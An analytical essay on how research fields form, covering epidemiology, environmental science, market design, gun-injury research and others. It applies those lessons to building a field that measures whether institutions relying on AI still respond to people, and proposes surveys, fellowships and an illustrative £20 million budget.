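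New York City's law on hiring software shows the risk of letting clients decide whether a duty applies to them. Since July 2023, employers who screen candidates with software that largely replaces human judgement have had to publish an independent audit for race and sex bias. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Most of the others weren't necessarily breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software meets that definition. An employer can avoid paying for an audit by insisting that a manager makes the final decision, even if the manager never disagrees with the software's ranking.

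Each time insurers write a policy, they have to decide whether to cover the customer's AI system and at what price. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover, backed by Lloyd's of London insurers, for losses when an AI tool performs worse than it did when first assessed. Someone has to measure that performance, and a few start-ups now sell standards and tests for doing so. Other insurers would rather not cover AI, and since January 2026 American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes claims involving generative AI. Even insurers keen to cover AI only need to know about losses that somebody can claim. If a town's planning officers stop responding to residents, the residents have no financial loss to claim.

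Public purchasers are more promising because they run the institutions in question. A ministry has to decide whether to buy a system, renew the contract, or keep enough trained staff to cope if the supplier raises its price. Canada's federal departments must answer a published questionnaire before they automate decisions about people, and must get outside experts to review the systems with the greatest impact. But officials can have strong reasons to avoid investigating a question once a system is running. Under Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, the government automatically demanded money from benefit recipients based on averaged income. In 2018 a department asked a law firm whether this was lawful, received draft advice that it was not, and never had the advice finalised. The government abandoned the method only after a court case in 2019.

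Large pension funds own small parts of thousands of companies, so harm that one company causes elsewhere in the economy may still reduce their returns. They have to decide how to vote and which companies to press. In 2024, more than a third of the votes at Apple's annual meeting supported a union-backed proposal for a report on the company's use of AI. Funds pay for corporate data and voting advice, but no large fund is known to have paid for a measure of human influence. Fund managers might not welcome one, since the savings from replacing staff also raise share prices.

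Trade unions have the most direct interest in who makes decisions at work, and in Germany employers cover some of the cost of finding out. Under a 2021 law, when a works council (the elected body that represents a company's employees) has to assess the introduction of AI, it can call in an expert at the employer's expense without proving that it needs one. The council might ask, for instance, how often supervisors can overrule a scheduling program and whether they do. It then negotiates over the system, so the answer affects a real decision, and each new system brings another decision. The council may still prefer not to learn that the software does a job as well without the employees it represents. Each report also stays within one company, usually in the expert's preferred format.

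Courts rarely buy research, but litigants do. In Houston, a teachers' union sued over a secret formula that the school district used to evaluate teachers and sometimes dismiss them. The teachers' experts could not reproduce the scores, and in 2017 a federal judge allowed the claim to go to trial because teachers had no way to check whether their scores were correct. The district settled and agreed not to use unverifiable scores to dismiss anyone. Lawsuits give experts a precise question and a hostile audience, but the parties tend to settle as soon as the findings look bad for one side, and then nobody publishes them.

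Society-level alignment only just rates "partial" on the condition of having paying clients. No regular buyer pays to find out whether an institution as a whole still responds to people. Works councils sometimes pay for answers to a similar question, though nobody seems to have counted how often. Other buyers pay every year for answers to related questions about bias, legal compliance or the reliability of a product.

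### Why harms to everyone have no natural buyer

Suppose a city of two million people automates its planning office, and the office becomes slightly worse at responding to objections. Each resident loses something they would value at £3 a year, or £6 million in total. A £300,000 study that led to a remedy would pay for itself twenty times over in the first year. But no resident would gain more than £3 from it, and each would get that £3 whether or not they had contributed. The company that supplies the software might have £1 million a year at stake, so it could easily justify hiring consultants to argue that nothing is wrong. Mancur Olson described this problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), where he argued that a small group whose members each have a lot to gain will usually organise more easily than a large group whose members each have a little to lose.

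Air pollution has the same structure, and so did contaminated land until the law made somebody pay to clean it up. Loss of influence is harder still, because it can remove the people who would have noticed it. A supplier sees its sales figures every quarter, but a ministry will pay to find out whether its staff still understand their own decisions only if somebody there suspects that they don't. The experienced officials most likely to suspect this may be among the first to lose their jobs.

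A legal duty on a named person could create a client here too. For example, the head of a benefits office could be required to certify each year that the office could decide its cases for a month without the software. If they faced a penalty for certifying this carelessly, they would want a test before signing. They would also want the cheapest test that protected them, so someone else would have to choose the tester.

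## The order in which the conditions appeared, and what happened where one was missing

A law requiring officials to certify that an office could manage without its software would produce only paperwork unless a test for this already existed. But researchers who develop a test before any law or buyer calls for it may wait decades for someone to use it, as auction theorists did with their work. The dates of the three precedents give some idea of which conditions tend to come first and how long the others take.

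### Eleven years, nineteen years, forty years

The table lists the earliest arrangements each field could use, including those made for another purpose. A field counts as working once it has most of these five signs: shared measures, teachable methods, recurring problems, paid positions and users.

| | Epidemiology (England, then the US) | Environmental science (US) | Market design (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
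| Data infrastructure | 1837, registration of deaths | 1958, carbon dioxide record; 1979, national rules for air monitors | Early 1950s, ranked lists for matching doctors |
| Legal mandate | 1848, death-rate trigger | 1970, impact statements and air standards | 1993, power to auction licences |
| Dedicated agency | 1848, General Board of Health; 1946, the CDC | 1970, the EPA | None; monitors inside grid operators from 1999 |
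| Funder | 1916, Rockefeller Foundation | 1951, Atomic Energy Commission | Around 1950, Office of Naval Research |
| Paying client | From 1847, towns; by 1925, life insurers | Early 1970s, builders who needed impact statements | 1993, telephone companies, then the FCC |
| Working field | 1918 to 1951 | Mid-1970s | Late 1990s |
| Years since the first condition | 81 to 114 | About 25 | Nearly 50 |

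No condition came first in every field. England had death records 79 years before the Rockefeller Foundation paid for a school of public health, whereas American ecologists had the Atomic Energy Commission's money before Keeling began his record. In market design, the navy's grants and the doctors' ranked lists began at about the same time but were unrelated.

The legal mandate never came first. It followed the earliest condition by 11 years in epidemiology, 19 in environmental science and more than 40 in market design. The law that created England's registers does not count as a mandate here, because it did not require anyone to act on a high death rate.

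Clients appeared at about the same time as the law. Liverpool hired Britain's first medical officer of health in 1847, under a local act passed the year before. American consultants were selling environmental impact statements within a few years of the law taking effect in 1970, and the telephone companies hired their auction theorists within months of the August 1993 law.

The dates at which a working field appeared are much less certain. If the Epidemiological Society that London doctors founded in 1850 counts as a working field, epidemiology's wait falls from at least 81 years to 13. Environmental science and market design took about five years to go from a mandate to a working field, because both could draw on people whom funders had supported for decades. In 1848 epidemiology had records, a mandate, an agency (which Parliament closed ten years later) and a few towns willing to pay, but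 it had no schools until a foundation paid for one in 1916. An earlier patron might have shortened the wait, but many doctors in the 1850s still thought that foul air caused cholera, and a school founded then might have taught a generation of students the wrong theory.

### Dissenters or laws

Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, treat new branches of science as the work of movements, which they define as collective efforts to pursue a research programme against resistance from colleagues. They think a movement is more likely to emerge when prestigious scholars are unhappy with the main tendencies of their subject. Its chances of success then depend on whether its members have access to money, jobs and other resources; whether they have places to recruit, such as laboratories, conferences and university departments; and whether they can present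 the new ideas in a way that appeals to what people in the subject already care about.

A demand-side account starts with laws and users instead. In this view, researchers take up a question because someone must have the answer by a deadline and will pay for it.

The two accounts differ on when a field's societies, journals and training courses should appear. If dissenting scientists build fields, these institutions should appear before the law, close to well-placed leaders. If demand builds fields, they should appear after the law, concentrate on the questions it requires people to answer, and shrink when the law's scope narrows.

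*Chemical Consequences* (Frickel, 2004) describes a fairly direct test case, genetic toxicology, which is the study of how chemicals and other agents damage genes. In 1941 Charlotte Auerbach and John Robson discovered, through wartime research on mustard gas, that chemicals can cause mutations. For more than 25 years afterwards, geneticists used such chemicals mainly as laboratory tools. They organised their networks around the organism they worked on, such as fruit flies or bacteria, and seldom compared results between laboratories. In the late 1960s a small group began to worry that ordinary food additives, drugs and pesticides might be causing mutations that people would pass on to their children.

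The group founded the Environmental Mutagen Society in early 1969. It had 87 members that June and 452 a year later. By 1976 scientists had founded eight more such societies and four journals, run training workshops, and developed dozens of tests for whether a chemical causes mutations. That year Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act, which made such tests part of the requirements for new chemicals and so created a formal market for the field's knowledge. Frickel considers genetic toxicology an established field by then, so scientists had organised the field before this market existed.

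He also disputes the founders' account, in which research accumulated steadily until public concern about the environment turned it into a new field. Thirty years of findings had led to very little cooperation between laboratories, and he sees no sign that a field was about to form without deliberate effort.

But many of the founders already worked in federal laboratories, above all Oak Ridge, whose biology director, Alexander Hollaender, had excellent contacts in Washington. Federal support for basic research fell by 10% in real terms between 1968 and 1971, which gave such laboratories a reason to look for work with more immediate benefits. Allen (2005), reviewing the book, lists new money, new laboratories, environmental activism and government interest as things that helped. The scientists lobbied and testified for regulation. They may well have expected it, in which case they were responding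 to demand that they were also helping to create.

Environmental consultancy fits the demand-side account much better. Engineering firms hired biologists because the law required impact statements, not because prestigious biologists had persuaded them. Explaining market design requires both accounts, since economists had developed the theory before 1993 but few of them designed real auctions until Congress set a deadline.

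The disagreement is partly only apparent, because the accounts explain different things. Frickel and Gross explain how a group of scholars wins prestige and a stable place in universities and laboratories. A demand-side account better explains why an official uses the results. Frickel and Gross's definition also leaves out new work that colleagues do not resist, which may include much of market design.

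*Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), a philosophical post on the blog Understanding Society, makes a different objection. It argues that the four propositions are generalisations about helpful conditions and explain little about how particular networks and institutions produced a particular change. The same objection applies to any list of five conditions. For example, we can know that a field had a funder without knowing whether the money paid for a course, a conference or ten uninterrupted years of work by one theorist.

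### Gun injuries after 1996

American research on gun injuries, which lost its main funder and later got it back, is the best documented case of a missing condition. Mark Rosenberg, the founding director of the CDC's injury centre, hoped to repeat what researchers had done for road safety. He told KFF Health News that from the 1970s the federal government spent $200 million a year on research to redesign roads and cars, and that death rates plummeted.

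In 1993 a study linked guns kept at home with a higher risk of homicide there. In 1996 Congress added the Dickey Amendment to a spending bill, forbidding the CDC to use its injury money to "advocate or promote gun control". Congress also moved $2.6 million from violence research to research on brain injuries, as The Trace (2022) reports. The amendment did not mention research, but the CDC was unwilling to test what it allowed. Congress later extended the rule to the National Institutes of Health (NIH). In 2013 President Obama issued a memorandum saying that research was allowed. According to *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research*, the NIH funded only three studies explicitly about firearm injury over the next few years.

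Federal spending averaged less than $500,000 a year from 2005 to 2015, according to The Trace (2024). ABC 17 News' *As guns rise to leading cause of death among US children* reports that Congress clarified the amendment in March 2018, a month after the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, and has set aside about $25 million a year since 2020. The Trace counted at least $137.1 million for 127 projects between 2020 and October 2024, compared with $24.5 million in the previous five years.

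In *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research*, Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026) did a wider search of grants from five federal agencies. The funding in their table totals about $53.7 million a year for 2020–22, but their text gives $536,600, apparently because of a unit error. An average of 65 published studies a year acknowledged these agencies.

The number of publications on gun violence has followed funding only roughly. Chien, Gakh and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018*, measured American gun violence studies as a share of all publications in the relevant subjects, which accounts for the general growth of science. They used a statistical model to find the years when the trend changed.

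| Period | Yearly change in gun violence studies' share of publications |
|---|---|
| 1984–1996 | Up 17.8% |
| 1996–2002 | No clear change |
| 2002–2011 | Down 8.4% |
| 2011–2018 | Up 20.4% |

Growth stopped in the year of the amendment, but the share did not start to fall until six years later, perhaps because researchers were still publishing work that had already been paid for. It then fell by 8.4% a year for nine years, losing more than half its value. By 2018 it had more than tripled, before Congress provided any dedicated money. The school shooting at Sandy Hook in December 2012 and the foundations' response to such events probably explain some of this recovery.

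Gun deaths had also fallen, from about 39,600 in 1993 to 28,700 in 2000, which might have led researchers to turn to other subjects. The steepest statistically clear fall in research was in the social and behavioural sciences, although one might expect the loss of health money to hurt clinical medicine most. The cut probably caused much of the decline in research, but these figures cannot isolate its effect.

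The new money seems to have had an effect of its own. HealthDay's *U.S. research into gun violence is growing, thanks to new federal funding* reports that between 2017–19 and 2020–22, clinical trials on the subject grew by 90% and published research by 86%. Trials are expensive, so they are the kind of study that is hardest to do without funding.

Much had survived the years of scarce funding. States still registered every death, as the law required regardless of the CDC's research budget. The National Institute of Justice, part of the Department of Justice, continued to fund studies of guns and crime. Someone with a salary, a computer and public death records can do useful work without a grant, and 47% of the publications from 1985 to 2022 that HealthDay describes had no funding. Another 38% had support from other sources, such as private foundations.

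The lasting damage was to people and data. In *Gun injury research gains steam* (Axios, 2021), Emmy Betz, who directs a firearm injury programme at the University of Colorado, said that well-meaning mentors had advised her against the subject when she started twelve years earlier. She thought the new grants were bringing in junior researchers. But someone whose mentor steered them away from the field in 1998 will not be supervising students in it today. *Shirtsleeves to shirtsleeves in three research generations* asks whether money alone will rebuild the field, since the field also needs established investigators who can train others. The National Institutes of Health now pay for such training.

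Data on anything beyond the death itself remained poor. *Information Needs and Data Harmonization* repeats an earlier judgement that the long gap in funding had left data sources "disordered and highly segmented" and useful only for narrow studies. Researchers with small grants had collected what each project needed, and nobody was funding a common format.

The funder may also withdraw again. In June 2026 a House committee approved a spending bill that would cut the CDC's gun violence work, as Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *House bill puts $48.8 billion toward biomedical research*. The Senate had not yet produced its own version.

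### Social indicators without a law

In the 1960s, American social scientists wanted the government to track the condition of society as carefully as it tracked the economy. Their movement took its name from *Social Indicators* (1966), a book edited by Raymond Bauer that grew out of a NASA project on how space exploration might affect society. The Russell Sage Foundation paid for further work, and prominent sociologists joined. The movement's prospects were good by Frickel and Gross's criteria.

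Senator Walter Mondale tried to give it a mandate with a bill in February 1967 that would have created a Council of Social Advisers and required the president to send Congress a yearly social report. He copied the design from the Employment Act of 1946, which had given economists a council in the White House and a yearly report. The Senate passed later versions of the bill in the early 1970s, but the House never did.

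The health and welfare department produced a trial report, *Toward a Social Report*, in January 1969. Mancur Olson, who had written *The Logic of Collective Action*, led much of the work. Federal statisticians then published three large volumes of social indicators between 1973 and 1980, but the Reagan administration did not continue the series. No law required the volumes and no official had to use them to make a decision, so ending them caused little trouble.

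The missing law may not have been the only obstacle. Mondale's critics could point out that economists were able to add up cars, haircuts and steel in dollars, and had a prevailing theory of what a government should do when unemployment rose. Sociologists had no common unit for adding infant deaths to burglaries, and a chart showing that both had risen did not suggest a policy. A council might have sponsored better methods, as the economists' council did, or it might have published charts that nobody used. Society-level alignment has no common unit either, so it could meet the same difficulty.

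The parts of the movement that survived had other supporters. The General Social Survey, which the National Science Foundation funds, has asked Americans about their lives and opinions since 1972, including how much confidence they have in Congress, the press and large companies. Researchers around the world still publish in *Social Indicators Research*, a journal founded in 1974. Britain's statistical office published a yearly volume called *Social Trends* for about forty years. The movement left behind records and a scholarly community, but it did not create a duty in the United States to act on the findings.

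### Facebook's data arrive late

Social Science One had funders, scholars and an agreement with Facebook, which owned the data. The political scientist Gary King and the lawyer Nathaniel Persily announced it in April 2018, soon after the news that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained millions of Facebook users' data. Facebook would supply records of which links people saw and shared. Academics would choose the projects, and a group of foundations would pay for them, so that no researcher depended on Facebook's money. Facebook would have no right to approve results before publication.

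These arrangements protected the researchers' independence but did not oblige Facebook to deliver anything. Its lawyers and engineers worried about privacy law, with some reason after Cambridge Analytica, and the work took far longer than planned. In August 2019 the foundations said they would start winding down their support unless the data arrived by the end of September. Facebook released the main data set in February 2020. It covered about 38 million links, and the company had added random noise to the figures so that nobody could identify individual users. The noise also made small effects harder to detect.

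In 2021 Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, noticed that the data Facebook had given researchers did not match a report it had just published on its most widely viewed content. The company then admitted that the data left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it could not determine. It apologised and blamed a technical error. By then some researchers had spent more than a year working with the faulty data. Giglietto could find the mistake only because he had the published report to compare the data with.

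Relationships formed through the scheme continued after it ended. Two scholars who had chaired its committees, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, led the academic side of a large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, which included experiments on real users' feeds. The study's independent observer described the arrangement as "independence by permission", because the company still controlled access. Persily concluded that researchers needed a legal right to data and drafted a law to create one. US senators introduced a bill based on his draft in 2021, but it did not pass. In Europe, the Digital Services Act gave researchers a right to data from the largest platforms.

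### Congress closes its technology office

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on the likely effects of new technology. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw it. For each study, its staff assembled a panel of outside experts and interested groups. The office published about 750 reports over 23 years. A 1983 report found little evidence that lie detectors were valid for screening employees. Five years later Congress barred most private employers from using them this way, although unions and others had also campaigned for the ban.

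In 1995 a new Republican majority stopped funding the office, which cost about $22 million a year, to cut Congress's own spending. Critics thought its reports took too long and duplicated work available elsewhere. Defenders replied that a careful study of a disputed technology takes time. Congress was the office's only client, and no committee was legally required to consult it or respond to its findings. Members could therefore ignore reports they disliked, and a majority could close the office without leaving any required task undone.

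The statute that created the office is still in force but unfunded. Outsiders kept the reports available online, but the staff dispersed, and Congress lost their experience of running such studies for quarrelling politicians. The Government Accountability Office began a small programme of technology assessments in 2002 and set up a larger science and technology team in 2019, so Congress took more than twenty years to replace a good part of the office. Several European parliaments, which had partly copied the American model, kept their own offices. Technology assessment survived mainly because the method had spread to other employers by 1995.

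### Why the successes prove so little

We cannot learn from three successful fields how often an early grant or law leads to success. Suppose a hundred groups try to found a field, ninety with a foundation's support and ten without. If nine of the ninety succeed and one of the ten does, the success rate is 10% with or without support. A historian who studied only the successes would find that nine out of ten had a foundation's support, and might wrongly conclude that the support made success more likely.

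Frickel quotes the historian Lynn Nyhart, who remarked that moderate institutional successes in science are rarely written about, though they may be much more common than new disciplines. He and Gross deliberately included failures when they developed their theory. But Frickel told Muehlhauser (2014) in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* that case studies alone do not produce general knowledge. He wanted to compare many movements across subjects, countries and decades, and was still working out how to identify them systematically.

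Cases in which a condition disappeared are somewhat better evidence, because we can compare the same field before and after. But politicians don't withdraw support at random. Congress acted against gun research when the findings had begun to matter politically, so the research might have met other obstacles even if the money had continued.

The conditions also cause one another, as when the loss of a funder left the data on gun injuries in disorder. It therefore makes no sense to add up their contributions as separate shares, such as 30% of a field from data and 20% from law.

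A few cases can still refute a general claim. Genetic toxicology became a field without a law first creating a market for it, and market design became one without an agency of its own. Data alone are not enough to create a field. Swedish clergy sent the state regular tables of deaths by cause from 1749, almost ninety years before England began, but Sweden did not develop a comparable profession of epidemiologists.

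Crises complicate this order, because one event can produce both the law and the field. Cholera frightened Parliament in 1848 and gave Snow his evidence in 1854. Deadly smogs in the 1940s and 1950s led scientists to study air pollution and voters to support clean air laws. The auction law followed no disaster, but it also depended on an outside event, a budget deficit. *Toward a General Theory of Strategic Action Fields* (Fligstein and McAdam, 2010) makes outside shocks one of the main elements of its theory of how groups compete for position. It argues that less powerful groups usually conform and wait for an opportunity.

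Britain's first two cholera epidemics are some evidence that a field's growth depends on more than shocks, and so that a field-builder can do more than wait for one. When the disease arrived in 1831, the government set up a central board of health, issued instructions to towns and dissolved the board once the epidemic had passed. The epidemic of 1848–49 left behind a public health act and a body of statistical work that doctors went on developing. By then doctors had the registers and Farr's classification. Much else had changed too, including a national system of poor relief and a famous report of 1842 on the filth of the towns, so the registers can't explain the whole difference.

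## What field-builders could supply first

A field-builder could prepare for the first scandal that leads a government to ask whether anyone still controls one of its offices. Death registers prepared British doctors for the cholera epidemic of 1848 in a similar way. Society-level alignment now meets each of the conditions it would need by then, but only to a small degree.

| Condition | Grade in late 2026 | Main reason |
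|---|---|---|
| Data infrastructure | Partial | Statisticians track firms' use of AI, but nobody has to record how offices divide decisions between people and machines |
| Legal mandate | Partial | European laws require assessments of particular systems and platforms, but not of whole institutions |
| Dedicated agency | Partial | British and EU bodies work on neighbouring questions, and none has people's influence over institutions as a duty |
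| Funder | Partial | Several funders could pay, but a researcher who wants five years of support has to combine short grants |
| Paying client | Barely partial | Works councils sometimes buy similar answers about one workplace, and nobody regularly buys them about a whole institution |

A private field-builder can't pass a law or create a public agency, but it can pay for things, some of them cheap, that make a law easier to write or an agency easier to staff.

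### Four questions before spending

A field-builder with limited money could put the same questions to every proposal:

1. Can a private actor supply it, or does somebody else have to agree?
2. Does it make other conditions easier to obtain?
3. What does it cost, and how long will it take?
4. Will it still be useful if the theory behind it proves wrong?

A proposal that needs someone else's agreement can still be good, but the field-builder should get that agreement before committing money. Of the remaining proposals, the field-builder should put first those that help with several conditions, as long as the budget can fund them until someone can use the result.

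The last question matters more here than it would in an established field, because the theory of gradual disempowerment could fail in several ways. People might resist and win, as Jedlička expects. He also points out that the gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI, which could stall. Or a small group might seize power suddenly, before the gradual process is complete. A forecast of the year states stop needing income tax would be of little use in any of these cases, but a record of who can reverse a refused benefit claim would be useful to claimants and tribunals in the first two.

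### Work that is ready to start

Raymond Douglas, one of Kulveit's co-authors, published a list of research projects in May 2025. He expected that a smart, motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of them in 10–20 hours. He most wished he could develop a set of indicators himself, but admitted he was making no effort to do so. He divided that project into smaller tasks: choosing which features of the world to track, finding ways to measure or approximate them, forecasting them, and assembling a balanced set that allows for important things nobody can measure.

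Historians could start on another part of the list straight away. Douglas wants to know how power moved between groups when the British aristocracy declined without much bloodshed, when a trading company ruled India, and when Norway became rich from oil without its government losing interest in its citizens. Computer scientists could build tests that reward a model for working well with a person. These tests are expensive because they need human participants, but developers could use them to improve their products.

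Other items are much further from being technical work. Douglas would like a theory of how a society and its members influence each other. He argues that giving individuals more votes is only part of the answer, because institutions also influence what people want and vote for. He guesses that we may have to wait for early forms of aligned general AI to solve this problem. A field-builder could support one or two theorists who want to try, but it is too early to build a training course around the problem. Few items on the list come with a named person who would use the answer, so anyone who adopts a project should find that person before starting.

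Lawyers and computer scientists have recently tried to organise a neighbouring field. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys three strands of research on designing AI systems that follow the law. Some researchers use the content of legal rules to decide how a system should behave. Others adapt legal methods of interpretation, so that a system told to "respect privacy" has a principled way to decide what this means in a new case. A third group borrows legal structures, such as an agent's duty to stay within the authority a client has given.

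Kolt and colleagues divide the work so that each group can begin without waiting for the others. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to build a website. Academics can test whether the agent copies copyrighted pictures, the developer can give it a tool for checking licences, and a government can require regular tests and publication of the results. The academics' tests are useful even if the government does nothing. The same division would suit society-level alignment. Researchers could measure how often staff catch bad AI recommendations, suppliers could build logs into their software, and ministries could ask for both the measurements and the logs in their contracts.

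Legal alignment also has advantages that society-level alignment lacks. Lawyers already have accepted ways of arguing about whether an act is legal, and developers have a reason to care, because a system that breaks the law could expose them or their customers to lawsuits. Nobody is normally liable when a planning office stops listening to residents. Kolt and colleagues describe obedience to law as a lower bound, and an office could meet that bound while handing much of its work to software.

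One of their open questions does concern society as a whole. AI systems increasingly help draft and interpret laws, including laws that apply to AI. Kolt and colleagues worry that the systems would then partly write their own rules without legitimate authority. A legislature could start to investigate this by recording which passages of a bill came from a model and whether anyone changed them.

### Five things to pay for

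Field-builders could publish a set of indicators with almost nobody's permission. A private actor has already published a small set on the website *Tracking AI Influence*. But Moon and Boudreaux found no widely accepted metrics for the loss of human decision-making, and the forum essay *I started with a workplace question* calls for indicators of how often AI influences consequential decisions. Some of the background data already exist. International IDEA's *Global State of Democracy Indices Methodology* (2026) describes a data set for 174 countries from 1975 to 2025, built from 155 indicators that various organisations developed. These data could show whether a country's courts or elections were already weakening before its government adopted AI. The data are national, though, so someone would still have to survey individual offices.

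The survey could ask each office how many adverse decisions its software proposed in the last quarter, who has the power to change one, and when staff last tried to work without the software. A second survey could ask members of the public whether they feel disempowered, as the forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests. The post also considers whether people can predict important things about a system's behaviour. For example, a claimant who can't guess which facts would change a decision will find it hard to appeal, even if the appeal form is easy to find.

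Survey prices range from tens of thousands of pounds to millions. Contracts Finder (2022), the British government's register of contracts, lists three years of research on public attitudes to data technology at £57,850. The UK Business Data Survey cost £411,840 for ten months, according to Contracts Finder (2025). Find Tender's *Product Safety Consumer Survey (PSCS)* lists an £800,000 contract, won by YouGov, for a consumer survey on product safety. Contracts Finder (2025) lists £6.33 million over two years for a yearly survey that will produce official statistics on how the public engages with technology policy. These surveys differ in their samples and standards, so a field-builder should decide which comparisons it needs before asking for quotes.

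A private actor can also supply tested statutory wording, though a legislator has to adopt it. The test is whether two people who apply a definition to the same files get the same answer. Suppose two teams read 200 files, label each one "reviewed" or "unreviewed", and agree on 170 of them, or 85%. If each team labels 45% of the files unreviewed, they would agree on 0.45² + 0.55² = 50.5% by chance. Their agreement is therefore (85 − 50.5) ÷ (100 − 50.5), or about 70%, of the way from chance to perfect, a figure statisticians call Cohen's kappa. The drafter can then study the 30 disputed files, rewrite the definition and run the test again with new teams.

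This work has no published price, but similar one-year projects in the *Systemic Safety Grants* from Britain's AI Security Institute cost up to £200,000 each. Tested wording would help most directly with mandates, and would also give agencies and auditors a shared measure. Even if the theory proves wrong, a clear definition of human review would help people who want to challenge an automated decision.

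*Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI, argues that governments should pass such laws before they come to rely on revenue from AI and lose their reason to serve citizens. It compares governments that rely on this revenue with oil states. Its claim that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is wrong, and Norway shows that a government with oil revenue can still serve its citizens. Drafting early could be useful even if the comparison is weak, because field-builders can test a clause and keep it for several years until a government wants it.

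A first commissioned assessment needs a willing city or ministry. Assessors could spend a few months in one office, sample its decisions, add some faulty recommendations to see whether staff notice, and watch a team handle ordinary cases without the software for a week. The office would also learn how it would cope if its supplier failed. Britain's data regulator paid £97,323.60 for a five-month study of how people feel about the use of their data in advertising, according to Contracts Finder (2026). A government study of which methods and data could show how smartphones affect children may be a closer comparison. It cost £179,852, according to a sidebar in Stotles' procurement listing *PRJ_4288 AI Labour Market Survey*.

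The field-builder would probably have to pay for the entire first assessment. It should ask the second client to pay part of the cost, because interest in a free report is very weak evidence of demand. If ten ministries praise the first report but none will pay even a tenth of the price of another, the field does not have a client yet.

Fellowships also depend on willing hosts, but Britain has a scheme that a field-builder could copy or extend. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, lends researchers to government departments (UKRI, *Policy fellows*). The fellows spend the first three months designing the research with their hosts. UKRI's *Sector transition* offers 50 positions of 18 months in 2026. The full cost of a core post in government can reach £180,000, of which UKRI pays 80% and expects the fellow's employer to pay the rest (UKRI, 2026). About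 four people applied for each position in the 2023 round (UKRI, 2025), so finding applicants may be easier than finding hosts.

To follow the Epidemic Intelligence Service more closely, the field-builder would need to add a shared course, a yearly meeting for criticism, and time for fellows to help other offices. The first fellows would have to write much of the course themselves. The AI Security Institute would be a natural host, since its *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* says the institute wants to map the research and develop new methods. A fellowship helps with almost every condition, because fellows can start records, test legal definitions, and later staff an agency or buy studies. Even if the theory is wrong, the government will have more people who know how its software affects decisions.

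A data-access agreement with AI companies is the hardest of the five to secure, because the companies can refuse. But some questions can't be answered without their records. *Who's in Charge?*, the first large study of disempowerment patterns in real conversations with AI assistants, found models writing complete scripts for personal decisions, which users appeared to follow word for word. Signs of potential disempowerment also became more common over time in users' feedback, perhaps because people were relying on AI more or because different people had begun to leave feedback. Outside researchers with access to other samples could help distinguish between these explanations.

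The agreement should set a delivery date, let researchers publish without approval, and give them some independent way to check the data. Social Science One let researchers publish without approval, but Facebook still delivered the data late and with an error. Nobody publishes a typical price for such an agreement, and lawyers could spend a year on it, so a field-builder should try to get one without delaying the rest of the programme.

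### An illustrative £20 million budget

The budget below illustrates how a field-builder might spend £20 million over three years. It uses the prices above, although none of them was for exactly this work. A large public survey at £6.33 million for two years costs £3.165 million a year. The budget uses the price of the business survey as an estimate for a survey of public offices, and the price of the smartphone study (£179,852, rounded to £180,000) as an estimate for an assessment.

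| Item and unit cost | Data-first | People-first |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly survey of public offices, £411,840 a round | 3 rounds, £1.2m | 3 rounds, £1.2m |
| Yearly survey of the public, £3.165m a round | 3 rounds, £9.5m | None |
| Fellows, £180,000 each | 12 fellows, £2.2m | 60 fellows, £10.8m |
| Research grants, mostly for work on company data, £200,000 each | 12 grants, £2.4m | 6 grants, £1.2m |
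| Tests of statutory wording, £200,000 each | 4 tests, £0.8m | 4 tests, £0.8m |
| Assessments of an office, £180,000 each | 6 assessments, £1.1m | 12 assessments, £2.2m |
| Courses, data storage, management and reserve | £2.8m | £3.8m |
| Total | £20.0m | £20.0m |

The best argument for the data-first split is that nobody can collect a baseline afterward. Nothmann, Farnham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Field-Level Progress Toward Systems Change*, advise funders to assess a field before they start, because people find it very hard to describe what conditions were like ten years earlier. For example, an official asked in 2036 how often she overruled software in 2027 would be guessing.

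The people-first split suits a field whose researchers don't yet know what to ask. A large survey has to keep its questions mostly the same from year to year, so poor questions would be hard to replace. Fellows who spend 18 months in benefits offices and courts could find out which questions officials can answer. Two groups of 30 would fit into three years if the first started in month 6 and the second in month 18, and the first group could help teach the second. If employers paid 20% of the cost, as they do under UKRI's rules, the same £10.8 million would cover 75 fellows. But there might be too few good hosts to use all the money, since 60 posts on one subject is more than UKRI offers on all subjects in 2026.

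People-first looks like the better choice for now. Both splits include the office survey, which would supply much of the baseline for £1.2 million. A smaller public survey, priced at £800,000 like the product safety survey, would also fit within the people-first reserve. The field-builder could pay for two assessments in the first six months, at about £360,000, and use what the assessors learn to write the survey's questions.

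Either choice could prove wrong, and the field-builder should write down in advance what would show this by the end of year three. The data-first split will have failed if offices' survey answers don't match what assessors find when they visit. For example, if four of the six offices say they could manage without their software and assessors find that three of those four could not, millions of pounds will have been spent on collecting reassuring answers that were mostly false. The split will also have failed if no auditor, legislator or outside research team has used the figures.

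A flat trend would not count against the survey, because three annual rounds could miss a slow decline. Suppose 600 out of 1,000 randomly chosen offices say they could work for a month without their software. With a new sample of 1,000 each year, the share would have to change by more than about 4 percentage points to be distinguishable from sampling error. If the true share fell by one point a year, it would fall by only two points between the first and third rounds. Surveying the same offices every year would help, but a slow decline would still be hard to detect in three rounds.

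For the people-first split, the field-builder could check how many of the 30 fellows who finished in month 24 were still working on the question a year later, in posts someone else paid for. If fewer than ten were, the programme would have trained people for jobs that do not exist. The threshold of ten is arbitrary, but choosing one beforehand makes it harder to explain away a bad result. The programme should also send two fellows separately to the same office. If such pairs still reached different conclusions in year three, the fellows would not have developed a method they could teach.

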